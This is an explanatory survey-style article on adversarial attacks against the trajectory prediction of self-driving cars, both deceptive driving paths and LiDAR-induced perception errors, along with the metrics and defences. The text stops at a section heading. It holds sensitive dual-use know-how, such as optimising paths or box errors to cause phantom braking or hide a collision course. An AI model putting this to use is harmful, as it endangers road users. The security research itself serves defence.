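# Attacks on autonomous driving that pass through perception to trajectory prediction, and the defences against them

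## The driving pipeline and the terms used for attacks on it

Trajectory prediction is the part of a self-driving car's software that forecasts where nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds. The car plans its own path around those forecasts, so a wrong forecast can make it brake, speed up or swerve for no reason. Security researchers have studied two ways to cause such errors deliberately. In a direct attack, someone drives a real vehicle along a path chosen to mislead the forecast. The self-driving car perceives the vehicle's movements correctly but extrapolates them wrongly. In an indirect attack, someone corrupts the car's perception, so the forecast starts from movements that never took place.

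The work on indirect attacks is recent and there is not much of it. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, present theirs as the first security analysis to run from LiDAR perception through to prediction. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and countermeasures, list just two papers that use physical objects to reach the predictor through perception, and three on direct attacks. (Attacks on camera-based trackers, which the survey lists separately, can also end in a false forecast.)

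### A parked car, seen from a passing one

In this example, a car is parked at the roadside and a self-driving car is about to pass it in the next lane. The self-driving car is the victim vehicle. The parked car is the target vehicle, the road user whose position or future path the victim vehicle will get wrong. Because the parked car never moves, any movement in its forecast is an error.

The driving pipeline starts with sensor data. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which gives typical sensor rates, describes a public driving dataset from Boston and Singapore that many of the attack experiments use. The recording cars carried six cameras at 12 frames per second, five radars at 13 Hz, and one LiDAR, a spinning sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, at 20 rotations per second. Each rotation produces a point cloud, the set of 3D points from which the laser light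 came back. The cloud outlines a parked car much better at close range, since objects 3 metres away contain up to 12,000 LiDAR points and objects 80 metres away up to 100.

The detector, a neural network, takes a point cloud and outputs a bounding box for each object it finds. Each box consists of the object's coordinates, dimensions and heading, plus a confidence score. Because a single box doesn't record movement, the tracker links each object's boxes over successive frames into a track. The software uses the track to derive the state history, which is the object's recent positions, speeds, accelerations and headings. A correct state history for the parked car repeats the same position, with a speed of about zero.

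The predictor takes the state histories of all the road users in view, and often a map, and outputs future coordinates for each road user. Lou and colleagues test two predictors, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, that both take five states, which span two seconds because the annotated frames of nuScenes are half a second apart. The forecast usually covers a longer period than the history. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses four observed states on nuScenes to forecast twelve steps, or six seconds. On NGSIM, a highway dataset sampled at 5 Hz, it uses three seconds of history to forecast five seconds. Some predictors output several candidate paths with a probability for each, so an experimenter has to choose which one to evaluate, and Zhang and colleagues use the most probable.

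The planner comes last. It takes the current states of the surrounding road users and the forecasts for them, and outputs the path the victim vehicle will follow. If the parked car is forecast to stay where it is, the planner can keep the victim vehicle driving as before.

Written as functions, the chain up to the forecast is:

```
forecast = predict(track(detect(sensor data)))
```

A slightly fuller version, close to the notation of Lou and colleagues, shows the time steps. D(t) is the point cloud at step t, step 0 is the present, and H is the number of states in the history:

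```
X = track( detect(D(−H+1)), …, detect(D(0)) )    state history
Y = predict(X)                                    forecast
P = plan(X(0), Y)                                 victim vehicle's path
```

Some self-driving systems do not use this modular design. *PAVE* (2025), a dataset for evaluating production vehicles, sets an end-to-end task in which one model produces a five-second plan directly from camera images and the car's own recent movement. Without a separate perception module, there is no explicit state history for an attacker to falsify. Such a model may well have other weaknesses, but the attacks and defences discussed here concern the modular design.

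### Where an attack enters

A direct attack leaves `detect` and `track` working properly. The attacker changes how a vehicle moves, and the predictor receives X + δ, where δ is a small deviation that the vehicle has actually driven. An indirect attack changes the sensor data D. The detector then outputs boxes that are slightly off, the tracker turns them into a false state history, and the predictor extrapolates from that history. An empty parked car can therefore be the target vehicle of an indirect attack, but not of a direct one, because a direct attack requires the vehicle to move.

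Both kinds rely on adversarial examples. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning for inputs that closely resemble an original input but change the model's output to what the attacker wants. In the textbook case, the model is a classifier M, the input x has the correct label y, and the attacker looks for a small perturbation δ such that M(x + δ) differs from y. This definition has to be adapted for trajectory prediction, because a forecast is a list of coordinates and is always wrong by some amount, so the attacker has to choose which error to cause.

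That decision becomes a loss, a single number that scores the attack, and the usual way to improve the number is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. PGD takes a small step in that direction, checks whether the perturbation is still inside a set of permitted perturbations, pulls it back to that set if it is not, and repeats:

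```
δ ← project( δ + step size × gradient of loss(x + δ) )
```

To lower a quantity instead of raising it, an attacker flips the sign of the step. In their direct attack, Zhang and colleagues raise the prediction error over up to 100 iterations. They let no point on the driven path shift by more than 1 metre, and they keep speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of the dataset's mean. Whenever a step breaks a limit, they shrink the whole perturbation until it fits. Lou and colleagues instead reduce the distance between the target vehicle's forecast and the victim vehicle's plan, and they base their limits on the box errors that objects near a parked car are found to produce.

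PGD needs gradients, but some operations between the modules are not differentiable, so an indirect attack cannot follow a gradient from the forecast back to the point cloud. Lou and colleagues therefore run PGD on the predictor alone and search separately for a way to produce the resulting state error.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model, except perhaps the outputs it returns to queries. Many cases fall in between. White-box access is a strong assumption for a commercial car, and researchers make it mainly to find out how bad the worst case is. Lou and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the detector, the tracker and the predictor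 but has no access to the victim vehicle's live sensor data, so even this white-box attacker has to guess some of what the car will record.

An attacker without gradients can still search for a perturbation. Zhang and colleagues' black-box version does this with particle swarm optimisation. It keeps ten candidate perturbations and moves them towards the best ones found so far, using only the predictor's output. An attacker can also use transfer, building the attack on a substitute model and hoping that it works on the real one.

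The demanding test for a defence is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of that defence. NIST counts this as part of the white-box setting and warns that the field has a history of defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

### Five ways to score a false forecast

The two oldest measures come from ordinary work on prediction, with no attacker in mind. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the forecast position ŷ(t) and the true position y(t), averaged over all T future steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is the same distance at the last step only:

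```
ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖ŷ(t) − y(t)‖
FDE = ‖ŷ(T) − y(T)‖
```

*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes two variants of the error measures for predictors that output several candidate paths. The first, minADE, scores only the candidate closest to the truth. The second, the miss rate, is the share of cases in which the forecast ends more than a set distance from the truth, for example 2 metres.

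Neither ADE nor FDE involves the victim vehicle at all. Lou and colleagues add three measures that do. Write p(t) for the path that the victim vehicle had planned without the attack, and p′(t) for its plan under attack. Average trajectory distance (ATD) compares the target vehicle's forecast with the original plan, and a lower value means a stronger attack. Planning-response error (PRE) compares the two plans, and there a higher value means a stronger attack:

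```
ATD = (1/T) × Σ ‖ŷ(t) − p(t)‖
PRE = (1/T) × Σ ‖p′(t) − p(t)‖
```

The third is the collision rate (CR), the share of cases in which the target vehicle's forecast path crosses the victim vehicle's original plan in at least one future frame.

CR counts collisions between a forecast movement that will never happen and a plan that the victim vehicle will probably abandon as soon as the forecast reaches the planner. The name is misleading because these are not physical crashes. A CR of 60% means that in 60% of cases the forecast gave the planner a phantom collision to avoid, even if no vehicles touched. The danger comes from the avoidance manoeuvre, for instance braking hard with traffic close behind.

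Other papers define collision rate differently, so their figures are comparable only when the definitions match. In *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024), it is the share of samples in which the predicted paths of a road user and its neighbours collide. In *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026), it concerns how often the self-driving car's planned path comes within a set distance of the paths that others actually took.

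PRE is the only one of the five that includes the planner's reaction, but it measures a plan on a computer, not the motion of a car. In their tests with a real car, Lou and colleagues call an attack successful when PRE exceeds 1 metre. In their dataset experiments, they count a lengthwise change in the plan of more than 2 metres as a sudden brake or acceleration, and a sideways change of more than 1 metre as a lane change. These cut-offs are reasonable, but they are conventions, and a planner that slows down gently and early could exceed them without endangering anyone.

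### Why a large error can be harmless

Suppose the victim vehicle starts 15 metres behind the parked car and drives at 5 metres per second in a lane whose centre is 3 metres to the side of it. The victim vehicle's original plan is to drive straight on. The forecast covers three seconds in six steps. In one invented case, the predictor forecasts that the parked car will move away from the road, across the pavement, at 1 metre per step. In another, it forecasts that the car will edge towards the lane at 0.4 metres per step.

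| Forecast for the parked car | ADE | FDE | ATD | Crosses the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put (correct) | 0 m | 0 m | 7.4 m | No |
| Moves away from the road | 3.5 m | 6.0 m | 10.0 m | No |
| Edges into the lane | 1.4 m | 2.4 m | 6.5 m | Yes |

The implausible forecast across the pavement is two and a half times as bad as the other by ADE and FDE, but it leaves the victim vehicle's path clear, while the forecast with the smaller error puts a car in that path. ATD correctly ranks the second forecast as more dangerous, although that forecast lowers ATD by less than a metre because the average includes the early steps, when the vehicles are still far apart. This is a good reason to read ATD and CR together.

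Lou and colleagues placed two pieces of cardboard near a parked vehicle and drove a real test car past. When the cardboard was at random positions, the predictor forecast a false path for the parked vehicle, but the path led away from the test car and posed no threat. They then searched for more effective positions. With the cardboard at those positions, the false path crossed the test car's planned path, and the planner braked suddenly.

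In their earlier work on the direct attack, Zhang and colleagues also measure the average deviation towards each of four sides (left, right, front and rear), because an attacker who wants to fake a lane change to the left gains nothing from an error to the right. They suggest that a real effect on the victim vehicle becomes likely when the average deviation exceeds half a lane width, about 1.85 metres. This threshold is sensible for a car in the middle of its own lane, but it would miss the parked car above, whose dangerous forecast deviates by only 1.4 metres on average.

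Displacement error seems to be a poor guide to driving quality even without an attack. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) ran three learned predictors with the same planner on 9,059 nuScenes scenarios and scored the driving on collisions, comfort and travel time. Lower ADE tended to go with lower scores, with a correlation between −0.34 and −0.40 depending on the predictor, and ADE had almost no correlation with the collision part of the score. The study used a single planner and argued for its own metric, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. Still, a large rise in ADE is not enough to show that an attack would make the victim vehicle drive dangerously, nor is bringing ADE back down enough to show that a defence would make it safe.

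## Direct attacks on prediction and how indirect attacks differ

Researchers studied direct attacks on the predictor before indirect ones. Lou and colleagues reused much of the direct method in their indirect attack, which they justified largely by the weaknesses they saw in direct attacks.

### How a small swerve becomes a large forecast error

A small deviation from a normal path can be enough to mislead a predictor. In a hypothetical example, a car is travelling straight ahead at 10 metres per second when the driver steers along a gentle curve, with a radius of 100 metres, for half a second. This moves the car only 12 centimetres off its old line but turns its heading by about 3 degrees. A predictor that simply extends the new heading for six seconds will put the car about 3 metres to the side, probably in the next lane, even though the driver straightens up and never goes there. Learned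 predictors are more sophisticated, but they also have to infer a lot from a few recent positions.

In the attack Zhang and colleagues describe, the attacker forecasts what the surrounding traffic will do over the next few seconds, computes the most misleading path that stays within the set limits, and drives exactly along it, possibly using software to control the car. They tested this on recorded traffic, with three learned predictors and 100 scenarios from each of three datasets. On average, the attacks raised average displacement error (ADE) by 167% and final displacement error (FDE) by 150%. In 62% of the attacks, the average deviation was more than half a lane width.

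Those figures are for attacks on a single forecast. A self-driving car makes a new forecast every fraction of a second, so an attacker who wants it to brake may need to spoil several in a row. This is harder because each position on the driven path appears in several successive state histories, and the attacker cannot optimise it separately for each. On Apolloscape, a dataset of urban driving, the single-forecast attack raised ADE by 239%, and 54% of the deviations exceeded half a lane width. When the attack had to last three seconds, which seems more relevant to safety, the rise in ADE fell to 142% and the share of large deviations to 22%.

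Even so, a sustained attack with a modest error can have a serious effect. In one case study, a car drives alongside the victim vehicle and never leaves its lane. The attack raises the forecast's average leftward deviation from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, which is well short of half a lane width, but the forecast path now crosses the victim vehicle's. Under the planning logic of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the victim vehicle would try to brake at 12 metres per second squared, which is beyond the limit configured for normal driving. In another case, the attacker changes lanes and the attack hides it by keeping the forecasts pointed straight ahead, so the victim vehicle detects the lane change 2.5 seconds late.

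*Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors* (2023) introduced attacks that pull the forecast towards a path the attacker chooses. Other attacks pull it towards the victim vehicle's path to fake a coming collision. Lou and colleagues try to do the same indirectly.

Most of this work measures success in a flawed way. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, point out that earlier attacks change only the past part of the path and then compare the forecast with the original future. Suppose an attacker plans to turn left but wants the victim vehicle to predict that the attacker's car will go straight. The deviations that produce this forecast might leave the attacker's car too fast or too badly placed to make the turn. The car would then go straight, and the experiment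 would record a large error even though the forecast was correct.

Zhang and colleagues partly guard against this, because their limits also cover the three recorded points after the altered stretch. Schumann and colleagues constrain the whole future path, so that the original manoeuvre stays possible. They also propose an attack in which the attacker's car hits the victim vehicle while the forecast shows it passing safely. This extreme form of the hidden lane change seems to be the most dangerous use of a direct attack, because the victim vehicle has no reason to react until very late.

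### Keeping the path drivable

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, set out to generate attack paths that a real vehicle could follow. They objected that Zhang and colleagues had taken their limits from dataset statistics, which are too coarse to ensure this. Their example about acceleration is not very convincing. They note that accelerations recorded in nuScenes go above 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a top sports car can manage, but the limit that Zhang and colleagues list for nuScenes is only 2.55. Their objection about steering is stronger, because when they ran Zhang and colleagues' attack on nuScenes, between 9% and 14% of its paths, depending on the predictor, turned more sharply than a real vehicle could.

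Their own method changes the controls instead of the positions. It uses a kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front and one rear wheel. With speed v, heading θ, acceleration a, curvature κ (how sharply the path bends) and time step Δt, the model is:

```
v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t) × Δt
θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t) × κ(t) × Δt
x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t) × cos θ(t) × Δt
y(t+1) = y(t) + v(t) × sin θ(t) × Δt
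```

The positions in nuScenes histories are too sparse to estimate acceleration (a) or curvature (κ) well, so the method first reconstructs a denser path that passes through the recorded positions and stays within a real vehicle's limits. It then adjusts a and κ along that path by PGD. The loss rewards forecast error and penalises getting close to other road users, straying more than about 1 metre from the original path, and exceeding the vehicle's limits. Every step in the model is differentiable, so the gradient of the forecast error can be propagated back to a and κ.

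Cao and colleagues report that the attack raised prediction error by more than 50% and planning-aware error by 37%. The planning-aware measures give more weight to errors that would change the victim vehicle's plan. For AgentFormer with map input, the attack raised average displacement error (ADE) from 1.83 to 3.39 metres. The earlier attack raised it to 2.34 metres on the same predictor, and to only 1.88 metres after Cao and colleagues corrected that attack's limits.

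Only about a tenth of the earlier attack's paths broke the curvature limit, so undrivable paths cannot account for all of the lost effect. The earlier method shrinks the whole perturbation to fit the limits, so tighter limits may leave it very little room. Cao and colleagues also ran it for fewer steps than the original. The comparison does show that drivable paths can cause large errors if the search is built around them.

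Five licensed drivers also looked at 50 of the generated paths and, on average, judged about two of them to break traffic rules.

They connected the attacked predictor to two planners in simulation to test whether the errors would affect driving. The collisions here are between simulated vehicles, unlike those counted by CR in Lou and colleagues' work.

| Planner | Collisions, one six-second plan | Collisions, new plan every half second |
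|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, keeps to the lane centre | 26 of 150 | 12 of 150 |
| Model predictive control, free to leave the lane | 10 of 150 | 7 of 150 |

The second planner also left the road in 43 scenes with a single plan and in 23 with replanning. Replanning clearly helps, presumably because new observations correct a bad forecast before the car has acted on all of it. Some of the remaining collisions may have happened only because the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and could not brake or steer away. The paper gives no count for the same planners without an attack. Still, these experiments are stronger evidence than a displacement error that a direct attack could cause a crash.

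### An attack that uses only yes-or-no answers

Both white-box attacks need the predictor's gradients, and the authors of *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) complain that much research on attacking trajectory prediction still makes this assumption, although most driving systems are black boxes to an outsider. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DTP-Attack*, rely on much less information. Their search receives a single yes or no for each path it tries, depending on whether the forecast is wrong enough:

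```
success(X*) = yes   if error( predict(X*), true future ) > threshold
              no    otherwise

find the X* closest to the original history X for which success(X*) = yes
```

The search starts from a random path that already fools the predictor but may be far from the original. It then alternates between a sideways step, which explores other paths at roughly the same distance from the original, and a forward step, which brings the path closer. It keeps a step only if the new path still fools the predictor, and it shortens its steps as it goes. In this way it follows the boundary between paths that fool the predictor and paths that don't, until it finds no closer path.

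Li and colleagues first tried to change the manoeuvre the predictor inferred, for example from driving straight to turning left. They counted an attack as successful if the forecast deviated on average by more than 2 metres sideways or 3 metres lengthwise and the path also passed a check on vehicle dynamics. The success rate was 76–81% for predictors without a map and 41% for Trajectron++ with one. Zhang and colleagues had also found that map input made Trajectron++ less sensitive, probably because the attacker's driving does not alter the map.

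In a second experiment, the researchers aimed only to make the forecast less accurate, and the average displacement error (ADE) rose by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2. These factors depend partly on the error thresholds the researchers set in advance, because the search moves back towards the original path until the error only just meets the threshold.

The paper describes the changes to the path as below 0.45 metres, but its figures, from 0.12 to 0.45, are averages over the path, so a single position could move further. The figures come from the accuracy experiment, although the abstract quotes them beside the success rates for changed manoeuvres. The paper also labels them as mean squared error but gives them in metres. If they are squared distances, the typical shift is between 0.35 and 0.67 metres. That is still small in a lane 3.7 metres wide, but a following driver might well notice it.

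The yes-or-no answer must also be computed from the predictor's forecast and the true future path, and the attack allows 1,000 such queries per scenario. A car on the road does not transmit its forecasts to nearby vehicles, so a realistic attacker would need a copy of the predictor, or a similar one, to query in advance. The result is therefore best read as showing that hiding the gradients offers little protection. Zhang and colleagues had already found that their black-box attack did almost as well as the white-box one, because the search involves only a few two-dimensional positions within tight limits.

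### Direct and indirect attacks compared

The indirect column below mainly describes the LiDAR attack of Lou and colleagues, because few other researchers have traced the error from perception through to the predictor.

| | Direct attack | Indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| State history | True | False |
| Possible perturbations | Paths a vehicle can drive | Box errors the attacker can provoke |
| Gradients | From the forecast back to the driven path | Through the predictor only |
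| Knowledge | The predictor, or a similar one | The detector, tracker and predictor |
| Action | Drive near the victim vehicle | Disturb its sensing, e.g. with objects placed beforehand |
| Victim vehicle's speed | Decides whether the forecast meets its plan | Also changes the false history itself |
| Persistence | Weaker over several seconds | Fades past a chosen point on the road |

The basic difference is the state history (first row), which also affects how easily an experimenter can tell that a forecast is wrong. In a direct attack, the correct forecast depends on what the attacker does next, which is why the objection of Schumann and colleagues applies. It doesn't apply to the parked car, because the correct forecast is known in advance.

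Direct and indirect attackers can each produce some histories that the other cannot. A direct attacker can choose almost any path that obeys the laws of motion. An indirect attacker can produce histories that no vehicle could drive. For example, Lou and colleagues found that objects near a parked car could almost reverse its detected heading from one frame to the next. However, an indirect attacker is limited to the errors the detector happens to make. Most of the position errors they found were within 1 metre, and the heading errors fell into a few clusters.

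**Gradients.** The direct attacks look simpler here partly because the experiments leave out the detector and tracker. Zhang et al., Cao et al. and Li et al. all feed the altered path straight into the predictor, which assumes that the detector and tracker would reproduce it perfectly. On the road, the path would first have to pass through both, and their ordinary errors might blur a deviation of 20 centimetres. Lou et al. attack these modules, so they have to run the detector for every object position they try.

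Direct attacks transfer to some extent between predictors. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 90% of the paths designed for one predictor also increased the error of another, although the error on the second predictor was sometimes only about 16% as large as on the first. An indirect attacker would also need a good substitute for the detector and tracker. Lou and colleagues further assume that the indirect attacker first drives past the scene in a LiDAR-equipped car to record roughly what the victim vehicle will record. The attacker can then leave, whereas a direct attacker has to be in the traffic at the right moment.

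The victim vehicle's speed matters to a direct attacker who wants the forecast to cross the vehicle's path at the right time. It matters much less for the forecast itself, since the error under attack hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues removed half or all of the other road users from the scene. In an indirect attack, the speed determines the positions from which the LiDAR records the scene, and thus which bounding-box errors enter the history. Lou and colleagues account for this by optimising over a range of speeds and concentrating on a fixed attack point, where the victim vehicle should make the false forecast.

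The attack point also explains why their attack fades. The predictors they tested depend most on the current state, and once the victim vehicle passes the attack point, the corrupted state becomes an older one. A car that braked may then carry on as normal. Direct attacks show the same dependence on the current state. When Cao and colleagues kept the attacker's current state fixed and changed only the earlier ones, ADE for AgentFormer with a map reached 2.23 metres, compared with 3.39 metres when the current state could change. But a direct attacker can keep driving and supply new misleading states, although Zhang and colleagues found that this makes the attack weaker.

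### When a second sensor can help

A second sensor cannot help much against a direct attack. If the LiDAR tracks a car drifting 12 centimetres to the left, a camera and a radar that work well will detect the same drift. All the sensors are correct, and the error arises only when the predictor extrapolates. The remedy has to come from the predictor (both 2022 papers tried forms of training against attacks), from information the attacker does not control, such as the map, or from a planner that allows for more than one forecast. The attacker's real movements also eventually contradict the forecast, but in the hidden lane change, 2.5 seconds may be too long to wait.

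An indirect attack gives the predictor a false motion history, which is why evidence from other sensors can contradict it. For example, the history may show a parked car moving. A radar that measures the car's speed as zero, or a camera that shows it in the same place, could expose the error before the predictor uses it. This only works if the attack has not corrupted the second sensor in the same way and if the software gives the disagreement enough weight.

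The same reasoning applies to an attack that fits neither category. In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2023) left the state histories alone and altered the map given to the predictor, which raised prediction error by 29% to 110% on nuScenes. They assume that the attacker can change maps on the server from which the car downloads them, a demanding assumption of a quite different sort. A second view of the other vehicles would be useless against this attack, since their histories are already correct, but a camera that compares the real lane markings with the map might help. The defender therefore needs independent evidence about the particular input that is false, which additional sensors won't necessarily provide.

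### A real movement that swaps two identities

In a harder case, the attacker only drives, but the tracker still produces a false state history. Suppose a van is parked at the kerb and the attacker drives slowly past it, 2 metres further out in the road. As the attacker's car draws level and partly hides the van, the tracker mistakenly assigns the car's bounding box to the van's track. The van's state history then has three positions at the kerb followed by one in the road. From this history, a predictor could forecast that the van is pulling out sharply and will continue across the road, although the van is still parked and the car is driving straight on.

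This is an indirect attack by the definition used so far, because the tracker is part of perception. From the attacker's side, though, it looks like a direct attack, since it requires only ordinary driving, with no placed objects or lasers, and every box is correct. Unlike in the attacks of Zhang, Cao and Li and their colleagues, no vehicle ever moved as the history describes. The distinction between direct and indirect attacks therefore has to rest on whether a single object moved as the history describes, not on the attacker's method.

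The case also qualifies the conclusion about second sensors, because a second LiDAR would only confirm, correctly, that there is one vehicle at the kerb and one in the road. The error is in linking the two boxes as the same vehicle. To detect it, the software would need evidence about identity, such as the colour and shape of each vehicle in the camera image, or a speed measurement showing that the vehicle in the road was already moving before it supposedly left the kerb. An indirect attack can leave every individual measurement true, in which case a check that compares only positions would miss it.

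### Are direct attacks impractical?

Lou and colleagues argue that direct attacks have limited use in the real world because a vehicle's physical limits make it hard to follow a computed path precisely, and because the path assumes that the victim vehicle drives at a certain speed. Zheng and colleagues add that the attackers may put themselves in danger. Both groups were presenting their own alternatives, so they had some incentive to stress these problems.

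The first reason is partly right. Earlier attacks did produce paths that no car could follow, but Cao and colleagues largely solved this by searching over acceleration and curvature. Precision is still a problem. Zhang and colleagues showed that deviations of at most 20 centimetres could still raise ADE by 86%. Such small deviations can help the attacker because they are hard to notice, but a driving error of similar size could cancel the attack. None of the three direct attacks described above was tested with the attacker 10 or 20 centimetres off the computed path.

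The objection about speed seems weaker, at least for the forecast. Zhang and colleagues repeated their attack with guessed futures for the surrounding traffic instead of the recorded ones, and the prediction errors were 95% as large. The test covered 75 scenarios and one predictor, and it measured only prediction error. An attacker who wants the victim vehicle to brake at a particular moment still has to judge its speed correctly. The danger to the attacker depends on the aim. Faking a lane change beside a car that then brakes is probably not very risky, but hiding a real collision course is dangerous.

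The largest gap in the work on direct attacks is that Zhang, Cao and Li and their colleagues used recorded data or simulation. Zhang and colleagues did make Apollo brake, but in a simulator. To show that the attack is practical, someone would have to drive a real car along a computed path past another car running its own detector and tracker, and repeat this enough times to measure how often the planner reacts. They should also compare the computed path with ordinary unsteady driving. If a random wobble made the victim vehicle brake nearly as often, the optimisation would add little.

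Lou and colleagues tested their indirect attack with a real car, which makes their tests more realistic than those of the direct attacks. The direct attacks have been tested more broadly, however. Lou and colleagues drove the car at only 5 and 10 kilometres per hour past a single parked car, with full knowledge of the models, and the effect fades after the attack point. They would need to show that the attack works at normal urban speeds, against models the attacker has not seen, and on a car that combines several sensors before calling it the more practical of the two.

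Even if no one carries out a direct attack, the weakness it exploits could still cause accidents. Zhang and colleagues note that a small fraction of normal paths look no different from their adversarial ones and show the same changes of speed and acceleration. A driver who is distracted or looking for a parking space might produce a misleading history by chance. This is a good reason to use direct attacks to test the predictor, even if they are not considered a serious threat.

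## How a perception error becomes a false forecast

An error in a bounding box passes through three steps before it reaches the planner. The tracker assigns the box to a track (association) and combines it with its earlier estimate of the object's motion (filtering). The predictor then extends the resulting state history into the future (extrapolation). Filtering reduces most brief errors, but extrapolation enlarges whatever remains, so the forecast error depends heavily on how consistent the box errors are across successive frames.

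### Association

When a new frame arrives, the tracker projects each track forward to where the object should now be. It then pairs tracks with new boxes to minimise the total distance between them, often using the Hungarian algorithm. A box that is too far from every track starts a new track. The tracker keeps a track with no matching box for a few frames before deleting it.

These rules already stop some errors. If an attack moved the parked car's box by 10 metres in a single frame, the tracker would probably leave that box out of the car's track. It would accept a box shifted by half a metre. Most of the box errors that Lou and colleagues provoked were within 1 metre, so a tracker would probably accept those boxes too.

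A wrong label can also disturb association, even if no box moves. Zhang and colleagues note in their 2025 survey of sensor attacks that Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, penalise a match between a track and a box of different types. In a test on nuScenes data, the researchers switched a nearby car's label from "car" to "motorcycle". The tracker started a new track for the "motorcycle" and, after half a second, discarded the car's old track and its history. The new track was too short for the predictor to use, so the car had no forecast. The researchers caution that the result depends on how the tracker and predictor are built.

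An error in the victim vehicle's estimate of its own position can also cause a false forecast, because the software uses that estimate to convert boxes measured from a moving car into fixed coordinates. In another test, Zhang and colleagues shifted the estimate by less than 1 metre. In the case they present, the predictor then forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the victim vehicle, although the detector and tracker were working correctly. Such an error displaces every object in view at once, so a row of parked cars would seem to move together, which a defence might detect.

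### Filtering and extrapolation: a worked example

Suppose the tracker measures how far the parked car is from its true position, in metres towards the victim vehicle's lane. The correct answer is always zero. The tracker keeps an estimated position x and an estimated speed v, and it receives a box at position z every half second. A simple filter updates the estimates like this:

```
e = x + v × 0.5           expected position, half a second later
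r = z − e                 gap between the box and the expected position
x = e + 0.5 × r           new position (position gain 0.5)
v = v + (0.2 / 0.5) × r   new speed (velocity gain 0.2)

forecast = x + v × 3      position three seconds ahead
```

The gains determine how much a new box changes the filter's estimate. A position gain of 1 would move the estimated position all the way to the new box, and a gain of 0 would leave the predicted position unchanged. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which works on the same principle but adjusts its gains to the expected noise.

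A predictor that simply extends the line through the last two boxes shows why a filter is needed. If the newest box is 1 metre off, the parked car seems to have moved 1 metre in half a second, a speed of 2 metres per second. The predictor would place it 7 metres from its true position three seconds later. The error grows sevenfold because the predictor estimates the speed over half a second and extrapolates it over three seconds.

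With the filter, the same false box gives x = 0.5 and v = 0.4, so the forecast is 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7 metres off. If the next box is correct, it puts the car at 0, where the filter had predicted 0.7. The filter then lowers its position estimate to 0.35 and its speed estimate to 0.12, which reduces the forecast error to 0.71 metres. After a second correct box, the error is only 0.07 metres. The forecast then errs in the other direction, by less than 0.4 metres, before it settles.

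Now suppose the box drifts towards the lane over three frames:

| Frame | Box error | Position x | Speed v | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 m | 0.20 m | 0.16 m/s | 0.7 m |
| 2 | 0.8 m | 0.54 m | 0.37 m/s | 1.6 m |
| 3 | 1.2 m | 0.96 m | 0.56 m/s | 2.6 m |

The drift gives a final forecast error of 2.6 metres, about 50% larger than the 1.7 metres from the single false box. Part of the increase comes from the last box being 1.2 metres off instead of 1 metre. A single false box 1.2 metres off would give a forecast error of 2.0 metres, so the earlier boxes in the drift add the other 0.6 metres.

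The order and direction of the errors make a large difference:

| Box errors, oldest first | Forecast error after the third frame |
|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 m | 2.6 m |
| 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 m | 1.3 m |
| 0.4, −0.8, 1.2 m | 1.5 m |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 m | 2.5 m |

The first three rows contain errors of the same sizes, but the steady drift does nearly twice as much damage as the others. Errors that point the same way in successive frames look like movement, while errors that change direction partly cancel out. An attacker needs this coherence over time more than large errors in individual frames.

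The last row is a constant offset, which at first causes almost as much forecast error as the drift. If the offset continues, the filter's speed estimate returns to zero and the forecast error settles at 1 metre, so the victim vehicle perceives a parked car slightly out of place. A drift sustains the false speed for as long as it continues, but an attacker whose box errors mostly stay within 1 metre cannot continue it for long.

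In the earlier parked-car example, the victim vehicle's lane centre is 3 metres to the side. If both cars are 1.8 metres wide, their outlines overlap once the forecast moves the parked car more than 1.2 metres towards that lane. Leaving timing aside, the single false box creates a conflict for one frame and the drift for two. The drift therefore gives the planner a second frame in which it might react, and it also produces a larger error. This advantage does not last, because a single correct box after the drift stops reduces its forecast error to 0.8 metres.

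Strengthening the filter to suppress false movement would also slow its response to real movement. If the parked car really pulled out at 0.4 metres per frame, it would be 3.6 metres from its starting position three seconds after the third frame. The example filter forecasts 2.6 metres, which is already a metre short. The filter receives the same input whether the movement is real or false, so no choice of gains can distinguish the two cases.

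Similar problems occur with pedestrians. In *Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos*, Yu and Zhou (2021) studied forecasts based on the output of a real tracker instead of hand-labelled paths. They found that small errors in a person's estimated position could change the forecast a great deal, because the forecast depends mostly on the most recent movement. As part of their remedy, they filter the movement between frames instead of the positions. They also make a new forecast from every tracked position and use agreement between forecasts to rebuild the tracks, which reduced identity switches by more than 65% on their drone videos. They tested this against ordinary tracking errors, but a coherent false drift might well produce forecasts that agree with one another, so the method might not correct it.

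### Why the newest state matters most

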